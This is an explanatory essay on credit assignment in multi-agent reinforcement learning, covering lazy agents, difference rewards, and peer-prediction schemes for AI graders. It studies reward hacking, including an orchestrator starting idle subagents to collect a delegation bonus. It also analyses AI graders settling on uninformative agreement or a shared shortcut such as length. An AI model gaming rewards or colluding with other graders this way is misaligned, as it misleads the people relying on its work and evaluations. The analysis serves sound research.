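A copied team reward gives every agent the whole team score, which removes the incentive to free ride. Some agents trained with this reward still learn to do very little while their partners do the work, even in tasks without the climbing game's heavy penalties for mismatched actions.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem. In one of their experiments, a single program controlled two agents and learned from their joint reward. It learned to use one agent well and left the other idle. Free riding cannot explain the result because there was only one learner.

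Their example is a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker player with 10%, and every shot by one uses up a chance that the other could have taken. Each shot by the weaker player then lowers the expected team score by 0.2 goals, so training teaches it to stop shooting. With practice it might have become as good as its partner, making the team harder to defend against, but the team would have scored fewer goals while it improved.

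The weaker player's inactivity is closest to a credit-assignment failure, because the reward reflects what a shot contributes now and not what practice would contribute later. It is not free-riding, since the player saves nothing by standing still, or a coordination failure, since the player could improve without any change by its partner. Measuring each shot's contribution more accurately would not help, because the poor shots do hurt the team, but letting the weaker player practise without its partner might.

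When agents each learn on their own from the team score, they also face what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. If an agent happens to be turning on the spot when its partner scores out of sight, the agent receives the reward too, and its learning rule makes turning on the spot more likely.

### Why the signal weakens as the team grows

Suppose each of n agents tosses a coin to decide whether to make an effort that adds 1 to the team score. All the agents contribute equally to the variance of the score, so one agent's choices account for only 1/n of it. To estimate what its own effort does, an agent can compare its average reward over m rounds with effort and m rounds without. The true difference is 1, and the standard error of the estimate is

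√((n − 1)/(2m)).

The difference is twice its standard error when m = 2(n − 1). An agent therefore needs 8 rounds in total in a team of three and 400 in a team of 101.

A penalty for effort makes this worse. If effort reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, the difference in its reward shrinks from 1 to 0.5 while the noise stays the same, so the agent needs four times as many rounds to detect it. A token penalty can therefore make credit assignment harder even when it is small enough for effort to remain worthwhile.

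Policy-gradient learners have the same problem. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of an agent's estimated gradient into a part from its own exploration and a part from everyone else's, which is roughly proportional to the number of other agents. Keeping the error constant therefore requires more data per update as the team grows. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from a global reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. With rewards that reflect local results, some methods need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 would then multiply the data by about 3 instead of 100.

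A noisy reward signal slows learning. Untrained agents mostly do nothing useful, so slower learning prolongs this period, and an agent whose exploration fades too early may never learn to contribute. Noise alone does not push effort down, because a learner overestimates the value of effort as often as it underestimates it.

### Comparing the team with and without an agent

A difference reward removes much of this noise. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the team reward minus the reward the team would have received without the agent. A common variant replaces the agent's action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, and keeps the other agents' actions the same.

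Suppose three agents check a document and the team scores 1 for each distinct error they find. Agent A finds errors 1 to 4, agent B finds errors 3 to 5, and agent C does nothing, so the team scores 5. It would score 3 without A, 4 without B, and still 5 without C. The table also includes the Shapley value, another way to assign credit.

| Agent | Errors found | Copied team reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
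|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | none | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If A finds three more errors by luck, C's copied team reward rises from 5 to 8 although C has done nothing, while C's difference reward stays at 0. If C finds a new error, both rewards rise by 1. An agent's actions always change both rewards by the same amount, because the score used for comparison does not depend on what the agent did. A difference reward therefore gives an agent the same incentives as the copied team reward, usually with less noise.

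Difference rewards mainly require the developer to calculate, for each agent, what the team would have scored without it. That is easy when the developer has a formula for the score, as in this example. In a task with many steps, the developer may have to simulate how the task would have gone without the agent, including how its partners would have reacted. Sunehag and colleagues note that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the state of the whole system.

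An agent's Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the amount the agent adds to the score when the agents join the team one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A adds 4 if it joins before B and 2 if it joins after, so its average is 3. The values always add up to the team score, which makes them suitable for dividing real money. Difference rewards add up to only 3 here, because neither A nor B gets credit for the two errors that both found.

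Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every possible subset of the team. Three agents have 8 subsets, but 20 agents have more than a million, so developers would usually have to estimate the values from a random sample of joining orders. Shapley values can also reward duplicated work. Suppose B puts 0.5 units of effort into looking for errors 3 and 4, which A always finds anyway. Under difference rewards, B does better to stop, and the team loses nothing. Under Shapley values, stopping would save B 0.5 units of effort but lose it 1 unit of credit, so B keeps looking.

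A less noisy signal seems to matter most in larger teams. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured the noise in a signal based on removing one language-model agent from its team. The noise was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. A less noisy signal did not improve training in teams of three, but in teams of nine, agents trained on a form of difference reward beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

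### Learning what each agent contributed

When a developer cannot calculate the missing scores, a neural network can estimate them. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, or COMA, does this with a central critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward from what all the agents observe and do. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) then calculates each agent's credit, called its advantage, as

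Q(actions taken) − Σ π(a) × Q(the same actions, but with this agent choosing a).

Q is the critic's estimate and π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the expected result if the agent chose again at random from its current policy while its partners' actions stayed the same.

Suppose agent C checks the document 25% of the time and skips the check otherwise. Given what A and B did, the critic predicts a score of 7 if C checks and 5 if it skips. The baseline is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.5, so checking has an advantage of 1.5 and skipping has an advantage of −0.5. The update makes checking more likely. The baseline does not depend on the action C took, so subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the updates.

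In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and ended with better results than other multi-agent methods that use critics. But it needs access to all the agents' observations and actions during training, and the credit it assigns to each agent is only as accurate as its critic. An agent that almost never checks gives the critic few examples of what checking achieves. Central critics also become harder to train as the team grows.

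*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) applies the difference to the immediate reward function, so it doesn't have to estimate the team's total future reward. If the reward function is unknown, the method trains a network to predict the immediate reward. This is probably easier than predicting the total future reward, but the network still has to be accurate for combinations of actions that the agents rarely try.

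Value decomposition does not compare the score with an imagined alternative. Sunehag and colleagues give each agent its own network, which estimates a value for each of the agent's actions from what that agent has observed. They assume that the team's value is roughly the sum

Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

Training works as follows:

1. Each agent acts, and the program adds up the agents' values for the actions they chose.
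2. The program compares this sum with the team reward plus the discounted value of the best actions at the next step.
3. It adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error in the sum.

The networks never receive separate rewards, but credit tends to go to the agent that can predict the reward. In Fetch, one of the test tasks, two agents collect objects and carry them to a drop-off point, and the team earns 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. When one agent was about to deliver an object, its own value estimate rose, while its partner, which might not be able to see the drop-off point, had no basis for predicting the reward. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action with the highest value in its own network.

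Across seven tasks, value decomposition did much better than separate learners or a single central learner. But in a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, where agents can block each other, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network weights. With shared weights, whatever the network learns from one agent's experience is available to the other, so neither can fall far behind. Sharing weights caused problems in another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

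That task, Checkers, also shows that an inactive agent is not always a problem. One player earns the team 10 for each apple and the other earns it only 1, so the second player should clear obstacles and leave the apples alone. A developer could check whether an agent is lazy or usefully specialised by replacing it with a more active agent trained for the same role and seeing whether the team score rises.

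The main assumption behind value decomposition is that the actions that look best to each agent separately are also best for the team. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls this the Individual-Global-Max assumption. QMIX, a later method, replaces the plain sum of the agents' values with a more flexible combination in which the team value never falls when one agent's value rises.

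The climbing game breaks the assumption. If both agents explore at random, the best-fitting sum gives the pair A and A a value of −9.2, when its true reward is 11, and gives C and C a value of 8.8, when its true reward is 5. Both agents would therefore start by choosing C, much like the ordinary Q-learners. Value decomposition helps identify which agent earned a reward, but it can still miss an outcome that requires both agents to change their actions together.

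### A key that one agent must leave for the other

Credit assignment is especially hard when nobody can see the helpful action. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task around such actions. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid with one key and a locked door for each agent. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn a further 1 when both doors are open, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and one that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it. An episode lasts at most 150 steps.

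Once an agent's door is open, dropping the key carries no penalty and can raise the agent's total reward from 0.5 to 1.5, so it has no incentive to free ride. Malenfant and Richards nevertheless found that agents trained with each of the nine methods they tested opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, which succeeded in at most a few percent of episodes. They ran each method ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task.

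| Method | How it works | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | value decomposition | stopped dropping the key |
| MAVEN | value decomposition with more varied exploration | stopped dropping the key |
| COMA | counterfactual baseline | occasionally dropped the key, without joint success |
| MAPPO | policy gradient with limited updates and a central critic | opened their own doors, almost never dropped the key |
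| SAF | learned communication and several policies | opened their own doors, almost never dropped the key |
| Independent PPO | limited policy-gradient updates with separate critics | one agent dropped the key more as the other did so less |
| Plain policy gradient | separate critics | seldom dropped the key, with occasional joint success |

MAPPO and SAF probably did not fail because of poor coordination. Their agents already knew how to open their own doors, so an agent that dropped the key could often have gained even if its partner's behaviour stayed the same. The results of the value-decomposition methods are harder to interpret because their agents also became bad at opening their own doors. These methods are based on Q-learning, and a single Q-learner with one key and one door did not get beyond 50% success even after an extensive search for better settings. Part of their trouble may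 therefore come from the delay between finding the key and opening the door rather than from having a partner.

Malenfant and Richards then told the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but this did not help. When they added each agent's last action to its observations, the plain policy-gradient agents began to open both doors much more often than random agents. With longer training, these agents reached a fairly high success rate, though their results varied a lot. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed.

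All the agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. If such a network receives the agent's last action as an input, it can record that the agent dropped the key and connect this with a much later reward. A follow-up supports this explanation. Agents that received their last eight actions did about as well as those that received one, but scrambling the order of the eight actions reduced success almost to zero. Agents that received two or four actions did worse than those that received one.

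It is less clear why the specialised methods could not use the same information. Malenfant and Richards suggest that shared estimates of value mix one agent's reward with noise from a partner that earned nothing. This fits the comparison between COMA and plain policy gradient, which are closely related, but COMA's agents shared a critic while the policy-gradient agents had separate ones. COMA's baseline also became unstable during training, which could have stopped its agents from learning even from the occasional key drop.

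Separate critics cannot be the whole explanation, because independent PPO also had them and still failed when its agents knew their past actions. PPO limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour, and this limit may work badly when the value of dropping the key keeps changing as the partner learns. The successful agents also shared a policy network, so they were not fully independent. The experiment therefore shows that a method designed to assign credit can do worse than a simpler one when the agents cannot see the actions that matter, but not that independent learning is better in general.

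An extra reward for dropping the key after use made learning faster, but a penalty for continuing to hold it led agents to avoid the key altogether. The agents stopped opening both doors when given only the individual reward, and opened both much less often when given only the joint reward, probably because they no longer had an early reward for learning to use the key. As in Cleanup, a mixture of individual and joint rewards worked better than either alone.

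Malenfant and Richards also developed a correction to the policy gradient that accounts for how the joint reward changes as the agents learn. A version that uses only the agent's own policy made the results much more consistent. It requires the developer to separate the individual reward from the joint one, which is easy in this task but may not be in others. The experiment used only two agents and a tiny grid, so it provides little evidence about larger teams, where the delay between a helpful action and its reward would usually be longer.

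### When hunting costs each predator something

Low effort under a shared reward can also be ordinary free riding. In *Sharing is Not Needed*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues trained simulated predators to chase a prey that was learning to escape. A predator bites by colliding with the prey, and one bite in five kills it. The predators then divide a fixed reward, and a setting called the selfish index determines how much each predator's share depends on its distance from the kill. At zero, all the predators receive equal shares, while at the highest setting the closest predator receives almost all of the reward.

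Each predator also receives a penalty proportional to the force it uses to move, however the group divides the reward. This penalty creates the incentive to free ride. Suppose a kill is worth 10, and a burst of speed carries a penalty of 0.2 and raises the chance of a kill by 5 percentage points. The burst adds 0.5 to the group's expected reward. If six predators share the reward equally, the one that sped up receives about 0.08 of that and loses about 0.12 overall. If each predator instead received the whole team reward, the burst would bring it a net gain of 0.3.

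Zhao and colleagues say that the usual training method, giving all agents the same reward function, effectively splits the reward among them. But their results on free riding apply only when the reward is split equally or the developer divides the team score by the number of agents, not when each agent receives the full team reward.

The equal sharers behaved as this calculation suggests. They hardly moved with even a small cost, and they earned no rewards once the cost per unit of force reached 0.01. Predators that kept the reward for their own kills still hunted well at the highest cost tested. Their kills also increased steadily with group size, while larger groups of equal sharers did no better or even worse. Rewarding only the killer makes the predators compete for each kill, and here that competition helps catch the prey.

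Zhao and colleagues also took predators that had learned to hunt for individual rewards and trained them for another 60,000 episodes. Those that switched to equal sharing became significantly worse at hunting, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that good hunting is not an equilibrium when predators share the reward. That is plausible when movement is penalized. But performance apparently also fell when movement was not penalized, and a predator gains nothing by standing still in that case, because even a small share of a kill is better than none. That decline looks more like credit-assignment failure, since an equal share does not depend on which predator made the kill.

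An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving every predator the full reward for each kill while keeping the penalty for moving. The incentive to free ride would disappear, so if the predators still hunted badly, the learning signal would be the more likely cause.

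## Two language models trained on one shared outcome

Zhao and colleagues' predators were penalized for moving, but a member of a trained team can also become lazy when effort carries no penalty and every member receives the full reward. A well-documented example is *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language models to solve mathematics problems. It splits the work between a planner, which breaks the problem down and gives directions, and a reasoner, which carries out the steps. Each turn consists of a message from the planner and a reply from the reasoner. Once the planner writes a finishing tag, the reasoner gives the final answer.

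In the version with several turns, both roles run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their instructions. Training uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at the same problem.
2. An attempt scores 1 if the final answer is correct and the planner ended the exchange properly.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
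4. Every turn in the attempt receives that same advantage. Updates make messages with a positive advantage more likely and messages with a negative one less likely.

If 8 of the 16 attempts succeed, every turn in a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and every turn in a wrong one has −1. A blank reply in a correct attempt therefore gets as much credit as the calculation that solved the problem.

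Wan and colleagues report an average gain of about 5% across seven benchmarks with one setting for the number and length of turns. With some other settings, the model repeated itself at length or gave empty replies after a few turns.

### How the reasoner lost its influence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that reasoners trained with ReMA often gave blank replies or copied the planner. In one exchange, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner ended the exchange, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. Under a repaired training method, the planner asked the reasoner to count the letters first. The reasoner found two Ls and two Es and reached the correct answer,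 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

To measure how much a message matters, Zhang and colleagues had the model predict the next message twice, once normally and once with its attention to the earlier message blocked. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. Suppose the model normally gives "yes" a 90% chance of being the next word and "no" a 10% chance. If blocking a message changes these to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. If it changes them only to 89% and 11%, the divergence is 0.0005, so the message had almost no influence.

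Before training, both roles had substantial influence. As ReMA trained a model with seven billion parameters, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 steps, the average reward also fell to zero. A model with three billion parameters collapsed after only 20 steps.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. Telling the planner to leave the calculation to the reasoner, and telling the reasoner never to give an empty reply, raised accuracy to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence.

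The fall in accuracy, from 75.0% to 74.4%, is weaker evidence than the fall in influence. The difference is three test problems, and Wan and colleagues had already published the same two scores for a different comparison. They reported 75.0% for one untrained model reasoning step by step and 74.4% for two separate copies of the model that exchanged one message each. It is therefore unclear whether the 74.4% belongs to the shared-weight system in which the reasoner's influence disappeared.

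### Why shorter exchanges get larger updates

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training objective, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the attempt so that long exchanges do not dominate training. They prove that when two continuations of the same conversation end with the same reward, the shorter one produces the larger update at a given turn, unless the longer one's update was larger before the division by at least the ratio of their lengths.

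Suppose that after the same plan, the reasoner either leaves its reply blank and the exchange ends after two turns, or does some work and the exchange takes six. Both attempts reach the correct answer with an advantage of +1, and their updates are equally large before being divided by the number of turns. The blank reply gets a push of 1/2 and the working reply a push of 1/6. The pushes would be equal only if the working reply's update were three times as large before the division.

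The division has the opposite effect when both attempts fail. With an advantage of −1, training discourages the blank reply by 1/2 and the working reply by 1/6. Zhang and colleagues' inequality implies that the shorter failure is penalised more, although they write that it is penalised less. The division therefore favours idling mainly when attempts tend to beat the group's average, for example after a good plan.

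Suppose 60% of all attempts at a problem succeed. After one unusually good plan, a blank reply leads to the correct answer 85% of the time and a working reply 95% of the time. Subtracting the group average gives average advantages of 0.25 and 0.35, which would favour the working reply. The division by the standard deviation scales both equally, so it doesn't change which is larger. But dividing by the number of turns, two for the blank reply and six for the working reply, gives 0.125 and 0.058. Training therefore favours the blank reply, even though blank replies make the team less accurate. The reasoner may first learn to idle when the planner has almost solved the problem, and then carry the habit over to problems where the plan contains a mistake.

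The explanation holds only if idle exchanges are shorter. During the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied replies did consistently have fewer turns than the others.

Free riding cannot explain the reasoner's behaviour, because the planner and the reasoner share one set of weights and one reward, which makes them a single learner. Sunehag and colleagues' experiment also had only one learner, a single program that left one of its two agents idle. The reasoner saves nothing by staying silent, and a larger share of the reward would not make it contribute more. This is a credit-assignment failure in which the signal is biased as well as noisy, so more training would average out the noise but reinforce the bias.

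### What the repair achieved

Zhang and colleagues' repaired method, Dr. MAMR, no longer divides by the number of turns. It also adds a small reward for a message's influence, based on how likely the model was to write the next message with and without it. Because each attempt provides only one continuation, the program averages this influence over messages from other attempts that have nearly the same meaning. The printed formula would reward messages whose removal makes the next one more likely, which is the reverse of what the text describes and presumably an error.

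The third change lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again, because early mistakes can mislead it in a long exchange. To score a restart, the program hides the earlier replies and checks how the probability of the final answer changes. A restart earns +1 if hiding them makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and −1 if hiding them has the opposite effect.

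The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.63 | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| One model alone, with GRPO | 45.70 | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| ReMA | 42.62 | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Dr. MAMR | 48.07 | 58.43 | 62.49 |

ReMA improved on the untrained model at every size, but training one model alone worked better. Dr. MAMR beat both.

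Zhang and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time from the 7-billion-parameter system. Its average score on four of the benchmarks fell from 50.0% to 45.0% when they restored the division by turns, to 43.6% without the influence reward, and to 47.2% without restarts. Correcting the objective alone was therefore not enough. These tests measured accuracy, so they do not show how much each change reduced idling.

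Several things make the size of the improvement uncertain. The model trained alone averaged 46.2% on the same four benchmarks, one point below the two-role system without restarts. To teach the model to restart, Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples prepared with GPT-4o, which may have helped in other ways. Two of the four benchmarks are so small that one problem changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. Four of the seven ReMA scores in the 51.97% average are identical to those that Wan and colleagues published for separate copies trained on a different set of problems, so part of ReMA's deficit may come from the training data.

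Another plausible remedy, scoring every turn with a separate model, made training collapse after about 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work.

### When one role can do the work alone

One role may do nearly all the work because the other has nothing useful to add. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a similar pair, in which a "thinker" writes some reasoning and a "solver" gives the answer. In some pairings, the solver did better alone than with the thinker's reasoning. In those pairings, a thinker that learned to stay silent would improve the result and use fewer tokens.

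In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on unchanged. A planner with one billion parameters soon passed every problem on unchanged, which avoided penalties for badly formatted plans. This may have been sensible, since a bad plan can be worse than none. A planner with eight billion parameters learned to choose more complex strategies for harder problems.

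An agent may have low influence because it stays silent and contributes nothing, or because its work is useful but changes little. A reasoner that confirms a correct calculation may hardly affect the next message, while a confident mistake may affect it a great deal. A reward for influence could therefore discourage confirmation and encourage distracting messages, although Dr. MAMR weights influence only a tenth as heavily as the outcome.

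A better test is again to replace the quiet role with a more active version, and to compare both teams with a single model that has the same total token budget. If the active version doesn't help, one-sided work is efficient. The gains from Dr. MAMR suggest that ReMA's reasoner could have contributed something useful. But ReMA also did worse than a single trained model, so a developer who can't repair the objective may do better by dropping the second role.

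### Separate credit for roles and messages

Li and colleagues have the solver also answer each problem without the thinker, and they credit the thinker with the difference in score, which is a form of difference reward. The solver needs a different formula, because without the solver there would be no answer to score.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on MATH500 was 74.4% before training, 75.4% with a shared reward and 77.6% with the difference reward. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, the difference reward lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 45.0%. Across four models and five benchmarks, the difference reward beat the shared reward in 13 of the 18 comparisons with reported scores. These comparisons don't hold total computation fixed, because the difference reward needs extra computation for the solver's solo answers.

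A shared baseline can create another problem when a team calls some agents more often than others. Suppose 90% of all attempts succeed, but the team calls a repair agent only when something has gone wrong, and half of those attempts succeed. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.3 across all attempts and 0.5 across those with the repair agent. Ordinary GRPO gives the repair agent an advantage of +0.33 for a success and −3 for a failure. If the average and standard deviation came only from attempts with the repair agent, it would get +1 and −1 instead.

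Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, prove that such a mismatch can make an agent's updates very large and training unstable. Giving each agent its own baseline raised accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts, by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search compared with ordinary GRPO. Separate baselines make the updates more even, but they do not identify which messages were useful, because all of an agent's messages in an attempt still share the same outcome.

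In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of a single message by replacing it and running the conversation to the end. This works when the written record contains everything the later agents read, because the program can then restart from any point. With four continuations per message, the ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other, while a learned critic had a correlation of 0.29. The method used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because the program regenerates only the messages after the replacement.

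Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose calculating each agent's Shapley value and dividing it among the agent's messages. When a team fails, their method looks for the first error and rewards later attempts to repair it. They have not tested the proposal, and one of their arguments for it seems mistaken. They say an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit, but this is true of difference rewards, not of Shapley values.

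### Rewarding a model for delegating

An orchestrator, a model that assigns work to other agents, can also fail by doing everything itself. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot, calls this problem serial collapse. Moonshot's orchestrator can start many subagents at once, but it may settle into working alone early in training, before it has learned to delegate well.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, so training does not have to work out whether the orchestrator or a subagent deserves the credit. The subagents cannot become lazy through training, but they cannot learn to work better with the orchestrator either. The reward is

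λ₁ × (bonus for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

The first term encourages the orchestrator to try delegating, but it is easy to exploit. If the bonus were 0.01 per subagent and a correct answer were worth 1, an orchestrator could earn 0.5 by starting 50 subagents with nothing useful to do, as much as it would gain by raising its success rate by 50 percentage points. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism.

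The second term is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents finish. An orchestrator could still earn this reward by assigning trivial subtasks that always finish. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training. According to Kimi's announcement, this encourages parallel work early on and gradually shifts the focus to success at the task.

Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps. This total includes only the orchestrator's steps and those of the longest-running subagent in each stage. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to divide it equally among three subagents, the total is 21 critical steps. If one subagent gets 50 steps of work and the other two get five each, the total is 51. Adding ten idle subagents would not change either total.

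On broad search tasks, the trained system ran up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and incorrect items, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But running more subagents does not always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### Does the size of each share matter?

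None of these training experiments varies each role's share of the reward while keeping everything else the same. Malenfant varied an agent's share but did not train the models on the payoffs.

A second method from Li and colleagues comes closest. The thinker and the solver rate themselves and each other, and the program turns the ratings into shares of credit or blame. The reward still depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. If the thinker's share is 0.7 and its average over the group of attempts is 0.5, it receives 1.04 instead of 1 for a correct answer and −1.04 instead of −1 for a wrong one. Adjustments this small show little about the effect of unequal shares. The results were mixed. On MATH500, the method raised accuracy from 57.8% to 59.2% for one model and made no difference for another.

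Wan and colleagues changed the planner's reward so that it depended on the reasoner repeatedly giving the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The planner began to write out full solutions, often including the final answer, and the reasoner began checking them. A typical checking phrase became 30 times as common in the reasoner's replies. Changing one role's reward can therefore change what the other role does, but this experiment changed the goal as well as the reward.

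A wider search of the literature adds little evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 papers and systems by the type of reward they use. Ten use a shared reward, four use individual rewards and fifteen use a mixture. Comparing their results would not isolate the effect of reward type, since they also differ in their models, tasks and training methods.

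To test whether free riding causes the low effort, researchers could train two separate copies of a model with a fixed penalty per token and vary only each copy's share of the team reward. If free riding is the cause, a copy should use more tokens as its share rises. ReMA would not work for this test because its two roles share weights, so a smaller share for the reasoner would only give its messages less weight in the shared update.

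## Graders and debaters rewarded together or against each other

ReMA's training problems had known answers, so a program could score every attempt. Often nobody knows the right answer in advance, for instance when AI agents review a long report or a large software change. A developer can then have several agents judge the same work and reward them according to how their judgements compare. Such schemes are known as peer prediction, and researchers first designed them for people who label images, review restaurants or mark one another's essays.

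The simplest scheme rewards two graders whenever they agree. Suppose they label work "good" or "bad", half of the work is good, and a careful grader is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. Two careful graders are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of items. Two graders who always say "good" agree on every item without reading any of them.

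Careful grading can still be an equilibrium. Suppose agreement is worth 1 and reading an item carefully reduces a grader's payoff by 0.08. Two careful graders get 0.74 each, and one who switched to always saying "good" would get only 0.5. But if both always say "good" without reading, each gets 1, and only the person who relies on their verdicts loses, much as buyers lose when sellers collude. The graders need no threats to keep this up, because one who went back to reading carefully would get only 0.42.

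### Subtracting agreement on different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for agreeing without examining the items. In the simplest version of their scheme, a grader gains 1 point for agreeing with a partner on the same item and loses 1 point if the grader's report on a second item matches the partner's report on a third. Since those last two reports concern different items, they can match only by chance or because both graders favour the same label.

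When half of the work is good, careful graders give matching grades to different items 50% of the time, so they earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 on average. Graders who always say "good" give matching grades to different items every time and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Graders who toss a coin also earn 0 on average.

If careful graders are right with probability p and a share g of the work is good, their average score is

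2(2p − 1)² × g(1 − g).

The score is highest when good and bad work are equally common. If 99% of the work is good, the score falls from 0.32 to about 0.013, and the developer must make the rewards 25 times as large to justify the same effort. This could be a serious problem for safety checks, where most of the work may be good.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, truthful grading is an equilibrium if the rewards are large enough and the scheme assigns items and partners suitably. No other equilibrium gives the graders a higher payoff if they cannot tell the items apart before examining them. But it is also an equilibrium for every grader to make no effort. When a partner says "good" regardless of quality, reading the work does not help a grader predict the partner's report. A grader who reads it anyway still scores 0 and loses the 0.08.

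The graders now face a coordination failure, since they would each net 0.24 if they all read carefully. A careful grader's average score is proportional to the share of potential partners who also read carefully. Because the effort of reading subtracts 0.08, it is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of them do so.

A few trusted graders can give idle graders a reason to work. Suppose all the ordinary graders are idle, but each has a 5% chance of being compared with a trusted grader who is right 90% of the time. Careful reading then earns 0.016 on average, which makes the effort worthwhile if the developer multiplies all scores by more than five. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any positive chance of being compared with a trusted grader is enough if the developer can scale the rewards accordingly. The scheme works without information about which graders are trusted.

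### When graders can share a shortcut

These results assume that a grader's only useful information about an item is their own judgement of its quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that graders can also see features that are easy to observe but irrelevant to quality. Suppose essay length is unrelated to quality, and idle graders call the longer half of the essays "good". They always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different essays, so they earn 0.5, more than the 0.32 they would earn by reading carefully.

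Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee that careful grading is the highest-reward equilibrium if it uses only the graders' reports and works without advance knowledge of how their judgements are distributed. The reports alone don't reveal whether the graders agree about quality or about something else. Larger rewards don't help, because they also increase the reward for the shortcut. Panels made up of copies of one language model may be especially vulnerable, because the copies probably respond to the same superficial features, such as length or a confident tone.

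The remedy is to compare some reports with a trusted evaluation. Gao and colleagues pay a fixed amount for most items but check each one with a certain probability, and pay a bonus that depends on how well the grader's report fits the trusted one. Careful work is worthwhile if

check rate × (expected bonus if careful − expected bonus if idle) ≥ cost of effort.

Suppose the trusted evaluator is also right 90% of the time and the bonus is Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. When checked, a careful grader expects a bonus of 0.32 and an idle one expects 0, so the developer must check at least 25% of items for the bonus to cover the grader's effort cost of 0.08. Doubling the bonus lowers the required rate to 12.5%. This rate doesn't depend on what the other graders do, so idleness is no longer an equilibrium above it.

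Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction for the unchecked items does not reduce the number of checks needed, for any of the general-purpose schemes they examined. In the essay example, graders who go by length earn 0.5 on every unchecked item, and a grader who starts reading loses that reward. The developer would need to check about 71% of items before a grader gained by being the only one to read, and 52% before careful grading by everyone earned more than making no effort. With a fixed reward for unchecked items, 25% is enough.

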